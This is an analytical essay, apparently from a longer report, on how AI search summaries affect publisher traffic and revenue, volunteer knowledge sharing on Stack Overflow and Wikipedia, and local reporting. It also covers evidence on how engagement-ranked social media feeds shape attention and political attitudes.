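Total readership fell far less. Chartbeat's publishers averaged 31.1 billion pageviews a month in the first seven months of 2026, down from about 32 billion in 2025. Google Search supplied only about 9% of pageviews in July 2024 and 5% two years later, so even a collapse in search traffic leaves most pageviews unaffected. Loyal readers, whom Chartbeat defines as those who visited on at least eight of the last 16 days, opened about as many pages as before. The number of new readers dropped by 14%, though, and publishers will have to draw their loyal readers of 2030 from today's new readers.

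These averages cover very different publishers. Search Engine Journal's *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* reports that search engines' share of pageviews fell from 21% to 12% in a year in North America but rose from 41% to 46% in Africa. Similarweb, another company that estimates web traffic, puts the fall in visits to the top US news sites at 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026 (Flynn and Fischer, 2026, *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*).

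Some companies that depend on search have done worse still. Ziff Davis, which owns the technology site CNET, said its visits from unpaid Google results fell by about 37% in the third quarter of 2026 (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). The magazine publisher People Inc. mainly blames AI search for a 26% fall in visits to its core websites, according to TheWrap's *AI Shopping Is Booming. For Publishers, Is This an Opportunity or Reckoning?* The same article gives Similarweb's estimate that search visits to Tom's Guide, a product-review site, were 64% lower in October than a year earlier.

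### How much of the decline AI Overviews can explain

The experiment makes it possible to check whether Overviews could have done all this. They appeared on 18% of searches in Pew's data from March 2025 and on about 42% in the experiment of early 2026. The two samples differ, but suppose that this was a real increase, that each Overview cuts clicks by 40%, and that people would otherwise click equally often on every search. Then clicks per search would have changed by a factor of

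(1 − 0.4 × 0.42) / (1 − 0.4 × 0.18) ≈ 0.90,

a fall of about 10%. Chartbeat's figure for the year to July 2026 is four times that. To produce a 40% fall on their own, Overviews would have had to go from appearing on no searches to appearing on all of them within the year.

Part of the gap may exist because publishers' readers have moved to AI Mode or chatbots, or because Overviews draw away more readers on phones or on news searches than they did in the experiment. But some of the decline has little to do with AI answers. Google Discover, which recommends articles to people who haven't searched for anything, sent publishers 34.3% less traffic in the year to July 2026, and Overviews on search results pages can't have caused that drop.

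The starting point also matters, because November 2024 was the month of a US presidential election and almost any later month would look poor beside it. Chartbeat itself warns in *Pageviews are down, but AI's impact is complicated* that 2024 was an unusually big year for news, though it adds that search fell while most other channels held steady. Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* describes an earlier analysis of 565 British and American news sites, in which search and Discover together supplied 15.5% of referrals in January 2019 and 19% in July 2025. That combined share had not collapsed more than a year after Google launched Overviews, though the growth of Discover may have hidden any harm from Overviews.

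Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that the number of people going directly to publishers or searching for them by name had been falling for some time, and that AI is not the root cause of publishers' lost traffic. Chartbeat's figures don't clearly support this. Direct visits rose from 13.5% to 15.9% of pageviews in two years, although the number of direct visits could still have fallen if total pageviews fell.

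The same ambiguity affects Chartbeat's headline figures. Search Engine Journal points out that the company doesn't say whether its yearly declines refer to numbers of pageviews or to shares of the total. The two declines compound to 53%, while the share fell by only 46%, so they probably refer to numbers of pageviews, unless the set of sites changed. Click rates can mislead too. Digiday's *Media Briefing* covered new data that a British regulator had ordered Google to release, and one publisher told it that the click rate on one of the publisher's sites had halved. The number of clicks had held up reasonably well because Google was showing the site's links far more often.

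### Google's reply

Google denies that its AI features have greatly reduced visits to websites. Its head of search published the fullest version of its case in August 2025 in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025), which contains no figures. She wrote that total unpaid clicks from Google to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier. She argued that people search more because of Overviews, that the clicks they still make are better, and that some sites lose visitors because users now prefer others, such as forums and podcasts.

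Her claim about the total doesn't contradict the experiment. If Overviews cut clicks per search by 15% but also cause people to search 18% more, total clicks stay about the same. In the experiment, people with Overviews made 98 searches in two weeks, and people without them made 93. The margin of error was about 17 searches either way, so this comparison alone can't rule out an increase large enough to matter. But the click counts for each person already include any extra searches, and they still fell by about a third on the affected searches, so extra searching did not make up the loss within two weeks. It might over several years, if people gradually learn to ask Google questions they once wouldn't have asked at all.

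The claim about better clicks has less support. Reid defines a quality click as one where the user doesn't quickly go back to Google. If Overviews mainly removed pointless visits, the remaining visits should have been longer on average. According to PPC Land, the revised paper finds no meaningful difference in how often people used the back button, how often they left within ten seconds, or how long they stayed. The missing visits were apparently about as good as the rest. Sen told Seufert that Google might be measuring something that happens later, such as purchases, which the extension couldn't record.

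Chartbeat's data offer Google a little support. Readers who arrive from search now spend 29.7 seconds on a page, down from 33.8, while direct visitors spend 16.5 seconds, down from 21.4, according to ECO's *Google Search cai 40% num ano como fonte de tráfego dos publishers* (2026). Search visitors are still the most attentive, and their time on the page has fallen less. Google may be sending more serious readers than it used to, or direct visitors' habits may have changed for unrelated reasons.

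Forums were among the sites that were supposed to gain traffic. The chief executive of Reddit, perhaps the best-known forum on the web, confirmed in autumn 2026 that the site's traffic from Google was declining (Search Engine Roundtable's *Daily Search Forum Recap*, 2026). Reid may have been right about forums in 2025, but the gains evidently didn't last for all of them.

### Phones, chatbots and changing habits

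The experiment covered desktop computers only. On a phone, an Overview can fill much of the screen, and Chapekis and colleagues note that it may show no sources until the user taps "Show more". Both differences suggest that sources lose more visits on phones, but no one has run the same experiment there.

It also leaves out people who ask ChatGPT or Claude instead of Google, because without a search there is no results page to alter. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) finds that Overviews also reduce visits to Wikipedia, and it cites research in which people who took up chatbots searched less and visited fewer small websites. Chartbeat puts referrals from AI tools at only 0.01% of publishers' traffic. These referrals grew eightfold in two years but declined during 2026. Axios, also using Chartbeat's data, had earlier reported the share only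 as less than 1%, and Chartbeat hasn't explained how the two figures relate. By either figure, links in chatbots' answers replace only a small part of the traffic publishers lost from search.

Two weeks is too short to see habits change. After the main study, Agarwal and Sen swapped the control group and the group without Overviews, and the people who had kept the extension (about 60%) again clicked more when it hid the Overviews. This suggests that the effect appears quickly and isn't limited to one group of people. Sen can imagine the effect shrinking if users learn to scroll past Overviews, as they learned to ignore other things at the top of a page, or growing if Google moves them towards AI Mode, where they visit other sites even less. Google could find out before anyone else because it can run the same experiment on millions of people, including on phones, and Agarwal assumes it already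 has.

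## Whether losing readers means losing reporting and shared knowledge

When an AI Overview replaces a click, a publisher loses a visit. This harms the public only if the lost visits reduce the publisher's income, the lower income leads to less original work, and people end up less well informed as a result. None of these steps is certain. A publisher may find other things to sell, or cut its marketing department and keep its reporters, and a rival may cover whatever it drops. Volunteers who write for Wikipedia or answer questions on programming forums earn nothing from visits, but they may stop if fewer people read their work or ask questions.

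### Two companies with falling traffic

People Inc.'s digital revenue rose by 2% to $289 million in the third quarter of 2026, despite the 26% fall in visits that the company blamed mainly on AI search. AdExchanger's *With Search Traffic Down 70%, People Inc. Bets On Revenue* gives two reasons. First, the company charged advertisers more, so revenue that depends on visits fell by only 6%, which implies that each visit earned about 27% more than a year earlier (0.94/0.74 ≈ 1.27). Second, revenue that doesn't depend on visits, such as events, social media video and licensing, grew by 15% and now makes up 43% of the digital total.

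But most of the company's growth in digital revenue disappeared as its loss of visits doubled. Three quarters earlier, according to AdExchanger's *People Inc. Says Who Needs Google?*, visits had fallen by only 13% and digital revenue had grown by 14%. Print was shrinking too, by 16% in the third quarter of 2026, and RTTNews' *People Inc. Q3 Loss Widens Sharply* (2026) reports that the company's total revenue fell by 3.6%.

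Future, the British company behind Tom's Guide and TechRadar, had a worse year. Press Gazette's *Falling traffic hits Future 2026 revenue as B2B business sold to Stagwell* reports that revenue fell by 4%, to £710.4 million, and adjusted profit by 19%. Website visits fell by 21%, according to MarketBeat's *Future H2 Earnings Call Highlights*, a machine-written summary of what Future's managers told investors.

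Part of the gap between revenue and profit comes from the kind of advertising that Future sells. Its income from programmatic advertising, which software sells automatically as each page loads, fell by 26%. Advertising that its own staff sell to companies grew by 13%, enough to make digital advertising grow as a whole. But MarketBeat gives the profit margin as more than 85% on programmatic advertising and about 30% on direct sales. To replace the profit on £1 of the former, Future has to sell

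£0.85/0.30 ≈ £2.80

of the latter. A publisher can therefore replace its lost revenue and still have much less money left over for journalism.

Future's revenue is an imperfect measure of AI search's effects because it peaked in 2022, two years before Google launched Overviews, and about a quarter of it comes from an insurance comparison site. Comparing Future's brands with each other is more informative, since they had the same management and faced the same economy. Press Gazette's *Future reveals it is still heavily reliant on Google* reports that in the six months to March 2026, brands that still depended on Google for their audience shrank by 18%, while brands with an audience on several channels grew by 5%. However, Future didn't say which brands were in which group, and technology titles may have had other troubles.

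### Publishers with less to fall back on

In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, producers earn money only from visits. Some small websites come close to this. AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic* describes a home improvement blog, Charleston Crafted, that lost 70% of its visits and 65% of its advertising revenue.

| Publisher | Period | Change in visits | Change in revenue |
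|---|---|---|---|
| People Inc. | Fourth quarter of 2025 | −13% | +14% (digital) |
| People Inc. | Third quarter of 2026 | −26% | +2% (digital) |
| Future | Year to September 2026 | −21% | −4% (total) |
| Charleston Crafted | March to May 2024 | −70% | −65% (advertising) |

The same article reports that the travel blog The Planet D lost half its traffic in the months after Overviews appeared, and that it laid off staff. Traffic then fell by another 90%, which would have left about a twentieth of the original audience. The blog closed in 2025. The music site Stereogum lost 70% of its advertising revenue. Its founder mostly blamed Overviews, but also Facebook and X for showing fewer links.

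Small sites also seem to lose a larger share of their search visitors. Money.bg's *AI унищожава интернет и малките независими сайтове са първите жертви* cites Chartbeat figures in which search traffic fell over two years by 60% at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 daily visits and by 22% at the largest sites. The financial accounts of publicly listed companies, which are the easiest to study, therefore probably understate the damage.

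Newspapers with many subscribers are much better protected. The Financial Times had record revenue of £566 million in 2025 and about 3.5 million paying customers (Tobitt, 2026, *Financial Times grows business to record revenue of £566m for 2025*). The chief executive of the New York Times told investors that AI search wasn't hurting its business because so much of its income depends on subscribers (as reported by Digiday). Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet left subscriptions out of their model, an omission that matters a great deal for newspapers like these. But both newspapers sell to readers all over the world, and few towns have enough readers to support a newspaper through subscriptions.

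### Layoffs that companies blame on search

Job cuts that executives attribute to search are easy to find. *Fresh redundancies at Future as tech brands hurt by AI Overviews* (Tobitt, 2026) quotes a memo in which Future's chief executive told staff that the decline in search was the main reason for a second round of cuts that year. The first round cut 45 editorial jobs. The second reportedly cut the entire staff of Android Central, a technology site that Future says it will keep publishing. The UK audience of Tom's Guide, another Future site, had fallen 55% from its level before AI Overviews launched.

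Some of the traffic losses blamed on AI Overviews began before Google launched them. Charleston Crafted's traffic began to fall in March 2024, but Overviews launched in the United States in mid-May. Business Insider cut 21% of its staff in May 2025, after its search traffic had dropped by 55% over three years, two of which came before Overviews. Google also changes its ranking rules often, which can cause a site to lose most of its search visitors even without AI answers.

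The Washington Post cut a third of its workforce in February 2026. Its editor, Matt Murray, described the cuts as a reset for the era of artificial intelligence (Folkenflik, *Bezos cuts one-third of Washington Post workforce*, 2026) and told staff that search traffic had nearly halved in three years, according to Press Gazette. The journalism magazine CJR reports that many people blame the paper's publisher instead, and that the newsroom had already lost about 400 people in four years. Executives announcing layoffs also have an obvious reason to blame an outside company such as Google.

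A company can lay people off without producing less. People Inc. made 196 people redundant in October 2026 but says it created 326 new roles during the year. It also says it publishes more than it did a year ago, partly because of AI tools. Press Gazette's *How People Inc moved beyond websites to embrace 'brand' era* lists some of the new work, which includes a satirical video series about interns at a fashion magazine. A count of articles or jobs would show growth even if the company did less original reporting.

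### When Google News left Spain

Publishers have previously blamed Google for taking their readers, and researchers could test the complaint in Spain. In 2014 the country passed a law that let publishers charge websites for showing extracts of their articles. Google closed the Spanish edition of Google News that December. If the service had been diverting readers, publishers should have gained visits when it closed.

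Spanish news publishers lost visits when Google News closed in Spain. In *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption* (2021), Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jeno Pal compared people who had used Google News with similar people who hadn't. After the closure, the former users read about 20% less news overall and viewed about 10% fewer pages on publishers' own sites. Small publishers bore almost all of that loss, because readers could find a famous newspaper without help. In *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (2020), Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil studied news outlets and estimated that the closure reduced daily visits to Spanish news sites by 8% to 14%.

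These studies are the best evidence that an intermediary can help the sources it draws on, and they are a reason to be cautious about assuming harm. But Google News showed a headline and a sentence or two, so people who wanted the story had to click. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan argue in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* that an Overview differs because it can satisfy readers without a click. Agarwal and Sen's experiment supports this argument, since people clicked more when the Overview was missing.

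A site that AI answers often cite may still benefit, as Spanish publishers once did. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which Reddit communities received more comments, from more people, after exposure to Overviews. Google has an agreement to use Reddit's data, and its Overviews link to Reddit unusually often.

### What newspapers cut when Craigslist took their advertising

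Researchers haven't yet measured how much AI answers have reduced original reporting, if at all. The best guide is an earlier online service, Craigslist, where people post classified advertisements, mostly for free. It took income from American local newspapers, which had earned a great deal from such advertisements and depended on that money to pay reporters.

Craigslist reached different US counties at different times between 1995 and 2009. *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2025) used these dates to separate Craigslist's effect on newspapers from the internet's other effects. It compared newspapers that had relied heavily on classified advertising with those that had relied on it less, before and after Craigslist arrived. The internet in general affected both groups, so if the gap between them widened just when Craigslist opened nearby,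 Craigslist was probably the cause.

After it arrived, the more dependent papers cut newsroom and management staff, especially editors who covered politics. The papers then published less about politics and lost readers, particularly those with a strong interest in politics. In the same places, fewer people split their votes between parties.

The result resembles the argument about accurate AI answers because Craigslist helped its users, and the harm didn't depend on anybody posting a false advertisement. Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu estimated in *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets* (2014) that Craigslist saved advertisers about $5 billion between 2000 and 2007. They also found that exposed newspapers raised subscription prices by 3.3% and lost 4.4% of their circulation. People who listed their cars on Craigslist may never have connected their free ads with the reduced political coverage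 in their local paper.

Unlike Craigslist, which took newspapers' advertisers and led readers to leave only once there was less to read, AI answers take readers directly, so a newspaper may also lose future subscribers. But many publishers depend on Google much less than local papers once depended on classified advertising. Search supplies only about 5% of pageviews across Chartbeat's network, so a typical publisher there could lose all its search traffic and be hurt less than a paper that lost its classified ads. At Future, by contrast, brands that rely on Google bring in at least 60% of revenue. The Craigslist study makes it very plausible that such publishers would cut original work if their income fell far enough, but it doesn't show that they have already done so.

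### Fewer posts on Stack Overflow

Researchers can count volunteers' work directly, without considering income. They have most often studied Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers where answers stay online for everyone. When a programmer asks ChatGPT instead, nobody else sees the answer.

Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared activity on Stack Overflow with activity on forums that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. These were Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and forums about mathematics, which early ChatGPT was bad at. ChatGPT probably didn't cause any decline that Stack Overflow shared with those forums. Their preprint, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), estimated that weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16% relative to the comparison forums. The published version, *Large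 Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (2024), covers a longer period and estimates a 25% fall within six months of ChatGPT's release. Some Russian and Chinese users got around the restrictions, so the true effect may have been larger.

A simpler comparison gives a similar number. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) counted questions with an accepted answer, meaning one the asker had marked as solving the problem. The count fell 26%, from 212,775 in the period before ChatGPT to 157,187 in the period after it. This figure has no comparison group, so it includes any decline that would have happened without ChatGPT.

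This step has the best evidence that AI itself was responsible of any between a lost reader and a less informed public. The evidence also fits the learning model of Acemoglu and colleagues, but the data can't confirm that people share less in public because they learn less. A programmer might learn just as much from a chatbot and not write any of it down in public.

### Were the missing posts worth having?

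Stack Overflow had millions of answered questions before ChatGPT appeared, and beginners often asked something that others had asked many times. If people mainly took these repeat questions to ChatGPT, the public archive lost very little and its volunteers had less tedious work. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites some evidence for this from Quinn and Gutt, who found that questions on a knowledge-sharing site became more complex after ChatGPT's release, as one would expect if people had taken the easy ones elsewhere.

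The votes that users give each post point the other way. Suppose that posts had an average score of 2 and that the missing quarter consisted of duplicates with a score of 0. The average score of the remaining posts would then rise to

2/0.75 ≈ 2.7,

an increase of a third. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in the feedback that posts received. They also found similar declines among experienced and inexperienced users, and concluded that ChatGPT was displacing more than duplicates and beginners' questions. Votes are an imperfect measure, because a forum with fewer visitors has fewer people to vote, and this could hide some improvement in quality. But it would take a sizeable coincidence for the two effects to cancel out, so the idea that the lost posts were mostly worthless seems wrong, at least for the first months after ChatGPT's release.

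Burtch and colleagues, whose work *Beyond Code* also summarises, found that questions on Stack Overflow declined but activity in Reddit's programming communities did not. They suggest that social ties protected the Reddit communities. Stack Overflow discourages small talk and closes repetitive questions, so people who came only for an answer had little reason to stay once they could get it elsewhere. People also stay on Reddit for company and argument, for which a chatbot may be a poorer substitute.

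### Readers and editors of Wikipedia

Google introduced Overviews for all American users in May 2024 but didn't bring them to the European Union until early 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used this delay to estimate the effect on Wikipedia. About 40% of visits to the English edition come from the United States, while the German and French editions have mostly European readers. The researchers took about half a million articles that existed in both English and German, and a similar number in English and French, and tracked monthly visits from search engines to each version from December 2023 to December 2024.

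After May 2024, search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German versions and by 4.82% relative to the French ones, a loss of about 100 million visits a month. An earlier estimate was apparently much higher, since *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) still cites a fall of about 15%. The 5% figure averages over all readers of English Wikipedia, including many who couldn't yet see Overviews. If Americans, who make about 40% of the search visits, accounted for the whole decline, their visits fell by roughly 13%, though Google had also launched Overviews in some other countries before the year ended.

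The estimate assumes that the editions would otherwise have moved in parallel. In the paper's own tests, the result stays statistically significant if the editions drifted apart after May by up to 40% of the largest shift before May (35% for French), but not if they drifted much further. This is reasonable evidence of a modest loss, but weaker than a randomised experiment would provide.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, has also reported a decline. In *New User Trends on Wikipedia* (October 2025), its product director Marshall Miller wrote that human pageviews in the preceding months were about 8% lower than a year earlier. He blamed AI answers in search engines and young people's preference for video. The foundation discovered the fall only after it got better at detecting bots, some of which it had been counting as human readers.

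Wikipedia doesn't necessarily lose editors when it loses readers, and there is little evidence that AI has reduced editing. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) sorted articles by how closely their text resembled what ChatGPT writes on the same subject. Among popular, fairly new articles, those that resembled ChatGPT's output lost more readers after its launch than those that didn't. The evidence that they were also edited less was weaker. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared twelve language editions and found no fall in edits or the number of editors, although readership grew more slowly in languages where people could use ChatGPT.

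There is older evidence that editors care about the size of their audience. In October 2005 the Chinese government blocked Wikipedia, which cut off most readers of the Chinese edition. Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu's *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute* (2011) reports that contributors outside mainland China, who could still edit, reduced their contributions by 42.8% on average. The block removed fellow editors along with readers, and it happened overnight, so this result gives no reason to expect a proportional effect from a 5% loss of search visits. Editors also usually start as readers, and if a smaller audience produces fewer new editors, edit counts may not show it for years.

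### Towns that lost a newspaper

The last step, from less reporting to a worse-informed public, has the weakest support. Research on it mostly covers American towns where a newspaper closed altogether, and it measures how governments and voters behaved afterwards, not what residents knew.

*Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020), by Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy, found that the interest local governments pay on their bonds rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points after a newspaper closed, probably because lenders want compensation when nobody is watching how officials spend the money. An extra 0.1 points on a $20 million loan would cost a town $20,000 a year. That is less than a reporter's salary, but a local government usually has many loans. *No News Is Bad News* (2024), by Ted Matherly and Brad Greenwood, found that federal corruption charges rose by about 7% in districts that lost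 a major daily. Corruption may have risen by more or less than that, since prosecutors don't catch everyone and may have relied on reporters for some of their leads.

Studies like these are hard to interpret because a declining town may lose its newspaper and its political life for the same economic reasons. The *Cincinnati Post* is a useful exception. It closed on the last day of 2007 because a business agreement with its rival expired, on a date the two papers had fixed 30 years earlier. *Do Newspapers Matter?* (2013), by Sam Schulhofer-Wohl and Miguel Garrido, reports that in the Kentucky suburbs where the *Post* had been strongest, fewer people ran for local office the next year, incumbents won more often and turnout fell, even though the surviving paper temporarily increased its coverage there. Turnout was still lower in 2010, but the other effects faded. Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido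 warn that their estimates are imprecise, as one might expect from a study of a few suburbs and a newspaper with a circulation of 27,000.

Closures may also make voting more partisan. *Newspaper Closures Polarize Voting Behavior* (2018), by Joshua Darr, Matthew Hitt and Johanna Dunaway, found that split-ticket voting (choosing different parties for president and senator) fell by 1.9% in counties that lost a newspaper, compared with similar counties that didn't. The Craigslist study found a similar change where papers survived but had smaller newsrooms.

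Almost all the effects in these studies are small, and they come from the loss of reporters who attended council meetings. The sites most clearly hurt by AI search so far cover travel, technology, music and home improvement. Their readers may miss them if they close, but their closure doesn't raise a town's borrowing costs. How far the research on closures applies to AI depends mainly on what happens to local newspapers.

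USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, owns many local papers in the United States. Its revenue fell by 7.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and it has begun a $100 million cost-cutting programme. A summary in Benzinga's *USA Today Co Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* mentions pressure on digital advertising from changing search habits. The hardest-hit part was "indirect" advertising, which the company doesn't sell itself. It fell by 32% but makes up less than 5% of the business, so it accounts for at most about 2 of the 7.4 percentage points. Lost search traffic may have hurt the company in other ways, but most of the decline seems to have other causes.

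## Whether AI assistants capture attention that public discourse needs

An AI assistant could harm public discourse without making a false statement, by taking up time that people would otherwise spend on the news and on each other. A newspaper that keeps all its reporters still can't inform a town whose residents spend their time on something else. Or people might spend as much time on public affairs as before but follow different subjects, such as a shouting match in the council chamber instead of the budget.

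The best evidence on both comes from social media, where companies have long ranked posts by how well they hold people's attention. Research on chatbots is newer, and little of it measures what users know or discuss about public affairs.

### How services earn money from attention

Time spent on one thing has to come out of something else, and the cost to public discourse depends on what people give up. British adults spend about 72 minutes a day on news, by Ofcom's estimate. Suppose that someone who is awake for 16 hours, or 960 minutes, starts chatting with an assistant for 20 minutes a day. If the time comes from all their other activities in proportion, news loses

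20 × 72/960 = 1.5 minutes.

If the time people spend with AI assistants all comes out of their news time, they lose more than a quarter of it. But if those conversations are about current affairs, their total time on news could rise.

How much a company gains from those 20 minutes depends on how it charges. A service that lives on advertising earns roughly

profit = minutes × (advertising income per minute − running cost per minute),

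so as long as the bracket is positive, every extra minute is worth having. A chatbot with a flat monthly fee earns the same however long a customer stays, and its owner has to pay for the computing behind each answer. In any given month, the ideal customer would pay and ask nothing. But people tend to cancel services they rarely use, so the owner still has some reason to encourage the habit.

A rule against falsehoods doesn't remove this incentive, because some true statements hold people's attention better than others. If 2% of readers would comment on an accurate report about the library's hours, and 6% on an equally accurate one about two councillors shouting at each other, a service that ranks stories by expected comments will put the second report first. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports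 that Twitter (now X) worked in a similar way in April 2023. Its software predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as reposting it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. An assistant could do something comparable by ending a correct answer about the budget with an offer to describe the shouting match.

### Turning off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on the effects of feed ranking, run with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part between October and December 2020, around the US presidential election (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The researchers randomly assigned some of them a feed with the newest posts first. The others kept the normal feed, which an algorithm ranks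 for each person.

According to a summary from the research team, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), people with the normal feed spent 73% more time each day on the platform than its average monthly user, and people with the newest-first feed spent 37% more. Turning off the ranking therefore cut daily time by about a fifth (1.37/1.73 ≈ 0.79).

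Fortune (2023) reports that some of that time went to TikTok, YouTube and other sites. A platform that holds people longer may therefore be taking some of that time from its competitors, which harms public discourse less than taking it from reading newspapers or talking with neighbours.

Without the ranking, political posts made up a larger share of the Facebook feed, by about 15%. But people were scrolling less. If the number of posts they saw fell in line with their time, the amount of political content they saw changed by a factor of about

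0.79 × 1.15 ≈ 0.91,

a fall of 9%. The newest-first feed on Facebook also contained 43% fewer uncivil posts and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, so it was hardly a clear improvement.

After three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, hostility towards the other party, how far apart people were on the issues, or other key attitudes. The result on knowledge matters most here, because these people spent a fifth less time on the platform than before and still were not detectably better informed about politics. The project's leaders, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, offered several possible explanations: three months may be too short, the platforms had already been around for years, and people also get information elsewhere.

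A companion experiment did change what people knew. The researchers removed posts that other users had reshared from some participants' Facebook feeds. This cut the political news they saw by more than half, and their knowledge of the news fell. Reshares include a lot of misleading content, but as Guess pointed out, they include even more from trustworthy sources. People were evidently also learning from posts that spread because they catch attention. Polarization again did not change significantly.

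### What people react to and what they want

People may stay on a service for hours because they like what they find there, which isn't attention capture. To tell the two apart, researchers have to ask people what they want as well as observe what they do.

Milli and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked questions about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see more like it.

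Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the ranked ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political tweets they preferred the unranked ones, by 0.18. The ranked political tweets expressed much more anger (0.75), and the ranked feed as a whole left people feeling worse about the other party (0.17). Twitter's internal tests had already shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, even though it chose political tweets they said they wanted less. On other subjects, there is little sign that what kept people on the platform conflicted with what they wanted.

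Rating 20 tweets in a survey is different from scrolling, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the tweets that each person said they valued most. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A service that gave people what they asked for could therefore leave them hearing less from their opponents.

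*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on how hostile posts affect the people who see them. A browser extension ran on the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 presidential campaign. It left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven, a language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as support for political violence or distrust of opponents. The extension moved these posts far down the feed for some participants and added extra ones for others, while control groups saw no change.

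People's feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer hostile posts, and cooled by 2.5 points when they saw more. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes. Oddly, adding 11 hostile posts a day had as large an effect as pushing 85 down the page, but each estimate has a margin of error of about two points either way, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the effect grows with the number of posts.

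These results may seem to clash with those from Facebook and Instagram because Piccardi and colleagues changed people's exposure to only one kind of post, while Guess and colleagues changed many things at once. Their newest-first feed reduced uncivil posts on Facebook but increased untrustworthy ones, and these effects could have cancelled each other out.

The paper's evidence on engagement is less alarming than the argument about attention would suggest. In the 2024 version, removing hostile posts had no significant effect on how long people stayed or how often they liked and reposted. Hostile political posts also got no more engagement than other political posts. A later version appeared in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*,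 people in that version who saw less hostility spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. Either way, the loss of engagement looks small, so a platform could probably show much less hostility without losing much of its users' time.

### Fewer news posts and more activists on X

A feed can also change which subjects people care about. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American X users in the summer of 2023 to use either the ranked feed or the newest-first feed for seven weeks. X had no part in the study, which 4,965 people completed. Some participants also installed an extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in each feed.

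| Share of posts | Newest first | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| From news outlets | 27% | 11% |
| From political activists | 22% | 27% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42% | 52% |
| With any political content | 47% | 50% |

X's ranked feed contained slightly more politics than its newest-first feed but less than half as many posts from news outlets. Measuring only how much politics people see would not have revealed the drop in news posts. Users' political attention was shifting from journalists to activists, even though every post could have been true.

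Among the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the newest-first feed, those who switched to the ranked one used X more. They were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. This is agenda-setting again, as in the experiment in which Fox viewers were paid to watch CNN. The direction of the shift reflects X's algorithm, which favoured conservative posts at the time, and another platform's ranking might push people another way. Switching had no effect on which party people supported or how they felt about the other side.

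Switching in the opposite direction changed none of these attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people who tried the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, and people who left it kept seeing the accounts they already followed. The two groups had chosen different feeds before the study, so differences in personality may also have played a part. But if their explanation is right, the null results from Facebook and Instagram are weaker evidence that ranking has no effect than they seem, because the researchers there only turned the ranking off. Likewise, an experiment that took an AI assistant away from people who had used it for years might find no change, even if the assistant had shaped their interests.

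### Who gets news from chatbots

AI assistants can draw large amounts of attention away from the news only if many people use them heavily. The broadest figures come from the Reuters Institute's annual *Digital News Report*, which surveys almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people used a chatbot for news each week in 2026, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. Much of the growth was in Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe, while Press Gazette reports no increase in Britain or the United States.

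Social media still reaches far more people than AI chatbots do. According to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026), 54% of respondents got news from social media and video networks, 52% from television and 51% from news organisations' own websites and apps. Including AI chatbots with social media and video networks raises the share only from 54% to 56%, so about four in five people who get news from chatbots must also get it from social media or video networks.

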